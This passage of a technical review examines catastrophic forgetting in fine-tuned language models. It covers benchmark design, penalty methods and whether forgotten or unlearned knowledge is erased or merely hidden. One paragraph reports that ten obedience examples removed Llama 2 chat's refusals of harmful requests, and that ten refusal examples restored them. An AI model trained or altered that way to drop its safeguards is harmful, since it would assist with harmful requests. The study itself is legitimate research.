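A more serious problem is that one score moved in the wrong direction. Post-training had lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 47.4 to 34.7, so a return to pre-trained behavior should have raised it. The score rose to 37.5 after training on biomedical documents but fell to 26.9 after training on the news passages. Models probably tend to return to pre-trained behavior, but they don't always do so.

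Another, simpler explanation for GPQA's small drop is that the original model scored close to chance. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% on average, and the model scored only 5.3 points above that. The drop of 1.9 points removed about a third of that margin. The change may be noise, but even losing all 5.3 points would have looked small next to the drop in mathematics.

### Testing a wider range of behavior

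*CapTrack* is an attempt to make the choice of benchmarks less arbitrary. It sorts a language model's abilities into three groups, called CAN, WILL and HOW:

- CAN covers what the model can do when the prompt is ideal, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in several languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, including whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
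- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions. Examples are producing a required format, calling software tools and keeping to commitments over several turns.

Thede and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models on legal or medical data and reported each result as a percentage change from the original model's score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%. These are average changes after fine-tuning on the legal mixture:

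| Ability | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% | Little change |
| Completeness of answers | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Gemma appears to have forgotten more than Llama when tested on knowledge, but less when tested on following instructions. Multilingual ability declined in Qwen, which appears to have forgotten little in this table, and hardly changed in Gemma. Llama had the largest multilingual drop, at 29.4%. Faithfulness to sources and the use of information in the prompt changed little in any family.

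Some of the largest changes were in how models handled incomplete requests, which a benchmark of complete, well-formed questions would not measure. Thede and colleagues cut the final question off a long prompt and checked whether the model recognized that something was missing. After fine-tuning, Gemma's score fell by 54.9% and Llama's by 17.5%, because the models more often just refused.

Forgetting also depended on the training method. Direct preference optimization trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other, and it penalizes departures from the original model. In a comparison with matched data and learning rates, it reduced benchmark performance by about 2.7% on average, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 12.7%.

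Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes in these scores are trade-offs that depend on the application, rather than damage. A lawyer, for example, may prefer shorter answers. A language model judges the answers for 14 of the 52 measures, such as completeness. With ten different judge models, the percentage changes varied by only about 1.1 points on average, so the choice of judge doesn't explain drops of 15% or more. All ten could still share a bias, for example toward longer answers.

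The general half of the training data makes some of the tests less independent, but it isn't clear that this data prevented much forgetting. It included programming, yet programming ability still fell in Llama and Gemma. Removing the general data in a separate experiment improved some abilities and worsened others.

### When the same tests guide the protection

Some methods protect a model with data from the same benchmarks used to test it for forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used low-rank adapters to fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC, and protected the model with data from the same three benchmarks.

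Before fine-tuning, their method calculates how sensitive the model's predictions on the benchmark examples are to each adapter weight. It then makes sensitive weights expensive to move:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k D_k\,(w_k-w_k^0)^2$$

The starting value of a weight is $w_k^0$, and $D_k$ is the sum of its squared gradients on the benchmark examples. (This form comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. Zenke and colleagues' penalty is also quadratic, but it calculates each weight's importance differently.) For comparison, they also tried a uniform penalty, which treats all weights alike and needs no benchmark data. These three settings learned about equally well:

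| | Average on the three old tests | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters alone | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Uniform penalty | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Penalty based on the benchmarks | 65.7% | 24.9% |

The uniform penalty raised scores on the old tests by 2.4 points without using those tests, so the gain is independent evidence of retention. The benchmark-based penalty added another 2.4 points, but this gain is harder to interpret because the penalty might protect abilities in general or mainly the ones these three tests require.

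Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. The penalty used one batch from each of three benchmarks, or 12 examples at the listed batch size of four. Sliwa and colleagues don't say whether these came from the training or test portions, but 12 questions could hardly affect the average either way. More plausibly, the penalty favors questions like those in the benchmarks. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength partly by accuracy on the same benchmarks, though on a separate validation split.

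The researchers ran a partial check by calculating the penalty from only one benchmark and testing on all three. Using WinoGrande alone or ARC alone was enough to reduce forgetting on all of them, so the protection extends to benchmarks that weren't used to calculate the penalty. But all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense or science, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still program, translate or follow instructions. They repeated the main experiment with a larger model and with harder mathematics, but measured forgetting on the same three benchmarks.

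Sliwa and colleagues give three practical reasons for their choice: the pre-training data are closed, other methods for limiting forgetting also need some stand-in for the old data, and earlier work used the same three benchmarks to measure forgetting. They also argue that developers publish benchmark scores for the abilities users want to keep, so it makes sense to protect performance on those benchmarks.

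This is a reasonable defense of the method, since it makes sense for a user who cares about everyday reasoning to protect the weights it depends on. But the scores still aren't good evidence that other abilities survived. Testing the existing models on a few unrelated benchmarks would show whether they did, without any further training.

### What makes a retention test informative

A retention test should be independent of every step taken to reduce forgetting. These steps include replay and penalties, but also choosing the learning rate, the stopping point or the weight of each model in a merge, because those choices can fit the result to a test too. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions prevents the model from memorizing them, but the benchmark still isn't independent if the model was trained on other questions of the same kind.

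Padmanabhan and colleagues train a model to predict a sentence without its preceding text as the original model would predict it with that text. To compare this method with others, they selected for each the learning rate that taught the most while lowering scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming by no more than about 5 points. This rule allows a fair comparison of how much each method can teach within the same limit, but the small losses on those three tests are partly a result of it and can't count as a separate finding. Scores on the other four benchmarks, which the rule didn't use, hardly changed, but they hardly changed under ordinary fine-tuning either. Better evidence comes from training without the rule at the highest learning rate they tried, where instruction following fell by 8.4 points with their method and 14.9 with ordinary fine-tuning.

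Picking the best-scoring of many versions also makes the chosen version look better than it is, just as it does with a loss. If 20 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score is on average 3.7 points too high, which would hide most of a 4-point drop. Testing the chosen version on a benchmark that wasn't used to pick it would reveal the drop.

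The original model also needs to score well above chance. Otherwise, as on GPQA, it has little accuracy to lose. Very easy tests can fail to detect forgetting, because a model may lose much of its margin on every question before any answer changes.

Leaked test questions can distort the result in either direction. If they appear in the further-training or replay data, the model may learn the answers and seem to have kept an ability it lost. If they appeared in the pre-training data, the original model may have memorized some answers, and forgetting those would look like a loss of reasoning. Researchers can search their own training data for test questions, but usually not the original model's pre-training data. Rewording the questions helps because a model is less likely to recall a memorized answer when the wording is new. *CapTrack* (Thede et al.) includes reworded exam and mathematics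 questions, although their purpose is to test sensitivity to phrasing.

Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many questions. Suppose 8% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 points. Even if researchers compare the results question by question, they need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. *CapTrack*'s two tests of multi-turn conversation have 80 and 155 items. Thede and colleagues ran every evaluation three times, but repeating the same questions doesn't make up for having few of them.

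Even if the model had not really changed, we would expect two or three of the 52 measures to cross the 5% threshold by chance. It is therefore sensible to use the full set to find possible losses, then retest the important ones with new questions.

### What a finite set of tests leaves open

A clear drop on one good benchmark is enough to show that further training harmed a model's performance, but stable scores on many benchmarks don't rule out harm elsewhere. Suppose the 28 benchmarks in *CapTrack* tested a random sample of a model's abilities, and each reliably detected damage to the ability it tested. A model with damage to 10% of its abilities would still have about a 5% chance of showing no drop on any of them.

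Researchers build benchmarks for abilities that someone has thought of and that are practical to score, so real benchmarks are not a random sample of a model's abilities, and damage may be more common in the abilities they leave out. It is also unclear how to count abilities. Mukhoti and colleagues list how to define a "concept" and how finely to divide concepts as open questions. A hospital that uses a model only to summarize discharge notes can test that directly, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses to test.

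## Telling erased knowledge from knowledge that is hard to reach

When a model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before further training, the knowledge may be erased, meaning the weights no longer store it, or hidden, meaning the weights still store it but the usual prompt fails to bring it out. Accuracy and loss can't separate these cases by themselves because both measure only the model's output. In a mild case of hidden knowledge, the model gives the right answer but in a place the scoring program doesn't check.

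Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If later training has completely erased the date, the final weights should look the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

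$$I(\theta;Y)=0$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ is the final weights, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can run this experiment on a real fact, so researchers try to get the model to produce the answer again. If it does so without being given the answer, the knowledge was there but hard to reach. Failure is ambiguous, because the knowledge may have been erased or the method may not have reached it.

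### Early attempts to bring answers back

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggested that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from its prompt, so the model applies its newest skill where an older one is needed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues report in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) that the old behavior returned when the prompts were less like the fine-tuning data.

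Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, report such a mix-up in a model that had just been trained on a topic-labeling task. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, it answered "Health and Wellness". For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it. They then searched for a meaningless string of text to add to each prompt, and with these strings the models got over 90% of the questions right.

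This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search ran separately for each question and targeted the right answer or the opening of a correct explanation. Such a search might also get right answers from a model that never learned the task. Running it on such a model, or searching for strings that produce wrong answers, would show how much of the 90% came from the model's own knowledge.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing the model on different facts from the ones they used to restore its memory. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as birthday and employer, and trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They taught it to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training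 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the last one. This shows that the facts survived, but because the retraining used at least 150,000 questions, it doesn't show that they could be recovered with little data.

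In a second experiment, training Llama 2 7B chat on only ten examples designed to make it completely obedient cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple, general behavior, so ten examples might teach it to a model that had never learned it. The biographies are better evidence, because a model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's.

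O'Neill and colleagues found traces of forgotten facts without any retraining. They taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one after another, by repeating a statement of each. By the end, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, a sentence stating that fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained something from a fact the model had learned later.

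In this experiment, a loss on the right sentence detected something that accuracy missed. O'Neill and colleagues call the evidence indirect because they didn't show that the model could still produce the answers. Training on invented statements may also make the model assign a higher probability to all such statements, so it would be useful to compare the loss on invented facts the model never learned.

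### Recall that returns without replay

Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to recover old facts. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues found a case in which a model recovers old facts while training only on new ones.

They also used made-up biographies with six attributes. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, giving the 2,000 people in set A answers from one half and the 2,000 in set B answers from the other. They trained a small Transformer on both sets until it recalled every fact, then trained it on 500 new people, with no further training on A or B.

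When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell from 100% to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93%, and then slowly declined to 73% by step 1,200. In a simpler Transformer without feedforward layers, recall of A fell as low as 12%.

The recovery must have come from knowledge that was still in the weights. For 86% of A's facts, the simpler model ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half, even when it recalled only 12% of A's facts overall. Most of its errors came from ranking an answer from the other half above the right one.

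### How a shared shift hides old facts

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a much smaller network that stores each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ belongs to that fact alone, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the common part comes from wording such as "The hometown of". The network turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i=W_1k_i$, rescales it to a fixed length (this is the normalization) and uses it to score every possible answer.

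At the start of further training, the network spreads its guesses about new people over both halves of the answers, but all the right answers are in one half. The errors on the new facts therefore have a common part that pushes toward that half. Because all keys overlap by roughly $\alpha$, each training step also moves the hidden states of the old facts:

$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

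Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together and the differences between them remain.

Normalization makes this shift more damaging, because a longer shift leaves less room for the part of the hidden state that identifies the fact. Suppose that this individual part has length 1 and the shift adds a part of length $s$ at right angles to it. After rescaling to length 1, the individual part is $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and the shifted part is $s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. Let the right old answer score 4 times the individual part, another old answer 2 times the individual part, and a new answer 3 times the shifted part:

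| Length of the shift | Right old answer | Another old answer | New answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 | Right old answer |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 2.12 | Right old answer |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 2.85 | New answer |

When the shift has length 3, the model answers the question incorrectly, although it still ranks the right answer above the other old answer. If the shift shrinks back to length 1, the model answers correctly again.

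The shift does shrink, because of how the network learns the new facts. At first, their individual parts point to wrong answers, so drowning them out lowers the loss and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts one by one, the individual parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in their way. Training then withdraws the shift from the new facts, and from the old ones along with them. For the length of the shift, Palit and colleagues derive

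$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ is the length of the individual parts. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the individual parts favor the right new answers over the network's current predictions. $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can point to the right half but can't pick an answer within it. $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ starts out negative, which makes $s$ grow, and later turns positive, which makes $s$ shrink. Without normalization the $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ term disappears, and in simulations the old facts never came back.

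Erosion instead occurs because each old hidden state also moves a little on its own, depending on which new keys resemble its key. Nothing reverses these small movements, so they add up. When the small network gets an old fact wrong, it is twice as likely to give the answer for the new fact with the most similar key as the answer for a random new fact.

### Restoring recall by removing the shift

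If the shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall of the old facts. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the Transformer's answer scores over all the old facts in A and subtracted that average from every fact's scores. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%. The correction is the same for all 2,000 people, so it can't contain any one person's answer, which makes the recovery better evidence of hidden knowledge than a successful retraining.

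Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent erosion. In the small network, blocking the shift throughout training avoided the collapse, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without blocking. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts reduced the collapse more than the erosion. It raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

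Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, on 422 facts, such as where companies are headquartered and which countries people are citizens of. The model recalled 87% of them before further training. They trained it on either invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities, countries and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. To remove the shift, they subtracted the top singular component, the largest single pattern, from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. This component typically makes up only about 15% of the change, measured by squared size.

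| New facts | Step | Recall of new facts | Recall of old facts | Recall of old facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Removing the top pattern also made the model lose some of the new facts, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. The edited model at step 400 recalled 66% of the product facts and 79% of the old ones, whereas ordinary training had kept only 72% of the old facts when it reached 66% on the new ones.

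With real products, the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product gives clues about its maker. A car model suggests a carmaker, for example, so the shared direction remains useful and training doesn't remove it.

The edit also kept the loss on a small sample of ordinary text close to its original value, while further training without the edit raised it. So at least some of this model's forgetting, as measured by loss, was reversible too.

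It is unclear how common this is in practice. Palit and colleagues studied only one pre-trained model, and they chose new facts whose answers didn't begin with the same token as any of the old answers, which is rarely true of ordinary fine-tuning data.

### Why one checkpoint can mislead

In the full Transformer, recall of A passes through 75% three times: during the collapse, during the recovery, and again during erosion. Nearly all the facts are still there the first time, but some seem to be gone by the end, since removing the top component restores recall to 100% at the bottom of the collapse but only to 88% at step 1,200. A researcher can't tell from a single accuracy figure which of these states the model is in.

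Comparing training methods after the same number of steps doesn't solve this, because one method could be at its worst when another has already recovered. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point in the simpler Transformer from step 34 to step 100. Comparing methods at the same accuracy on the new facts works better, but only if the number of new facts is the same. The low point came when the model recalled 38% of the new facts if they were about 500 people, and 89% if they were about 125.

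Repeated checkpoints show whether recall returns as the same training continues. Other methods of recovery answer different questions:

| Method | What success shows | Why failure doesn't prove erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several checkpoints | Recall returns with more of the same training | The facts may stay hidden, as with the real products |
| Trying other prompts | A user could get the answer from the model as it is | A prompt nobody tried might work |
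| Training a classifier on the model's activations | The answer can be read from inside the model | The weights may store knowledge that doesn't show up there |
| Retraining briefly | A small change to the weights makes the answer available | The retraining may not undo what hides it |

These methods can give different results for the same model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a Yi-6B model's score on some material fell from 78.9 to 0 after unlearning. Special prompts and examples in the prompt did not restore the score, but retraining raised it to 78.2. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024), models trained on random labels stopped doing a task correctly, but a simple classifier could still predict the right answers from their activations about as well as before.

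### Whether retraining teaches the answer again

A model that answers correctly after retraining may have learned the answer during retraining. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related objection that changing the weights produces a new model and so doesn't test the old one. That is true, but an answer that the retraining data couldn't have taught must have come from the old weights.

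To test whether unlearning erases knowledge or only makes it harder to reach, Deeb and Roger divided a set of unrelated facts into five parts, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. For facts learned in pre-training, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

They also checked whether retraining on some facts could help a model guess the others. After the same procedure, a model that had never seen their invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and much of the difference probably comes from taking the best result from several settings. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which the same further training raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had once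 seen the facts but did not raise it in a model that had never seen them.

Retraining doesn't always recover the knowledge. When a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, two of three unlearning methods left it with less than 35% of its original accuracy after retraining, little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger warn that this doesn't prove erasure, because each fact might be hidden in a different way, and retraining on some would then not reveal the rest.

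Other researchers measure how much retraining a model needs to recover an ability, much as the "savings" measure did in the field's early years. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) treats forgetting as spurious if one to three passes through 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse it. But a model that never had the ability may also need only 100 examples to learn an easy task, so the number means little without such a model for comparison. *Lost but not erased* (2026) makes such a comparison for speech models and finds that they relearn a forgotten language faster than the comparison models learn it.

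These controls work better for facts than for skills. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's, but practice on some programming problems helps with others, so improvement on held-out problems can't show whether the model is remembering how to program or learning it again. The remaining control is a similar model that never learned to program, and nobody is likely to have one for a large pre-trained model.

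### Whether the difference matters to users

The distinction between erased and hard-to-reach knowledge may not matter to someone who uses a model through ordinary prompts, because a fact the model can't produce is no use to them. That is a good reason to report accuracy under the usual prompt and to call a drop in it a real loss of performance. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues define knowledge this way, so that a model has a fact only if it can use it to answer the question. This definition describes their own result oddly, because it implies that the model lost most of its facts in 150 steps and got them back by training on other people's biographies.

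The difference matters more to a developer who has to repair the model. A new prompt, some retraining on related questions or an edit to the weights may recover facts that are only hard to reach. To restore erased facts, the developer needs the original training data or another source for them, and most developers who fine-tune an open model don't have its pre-training data.
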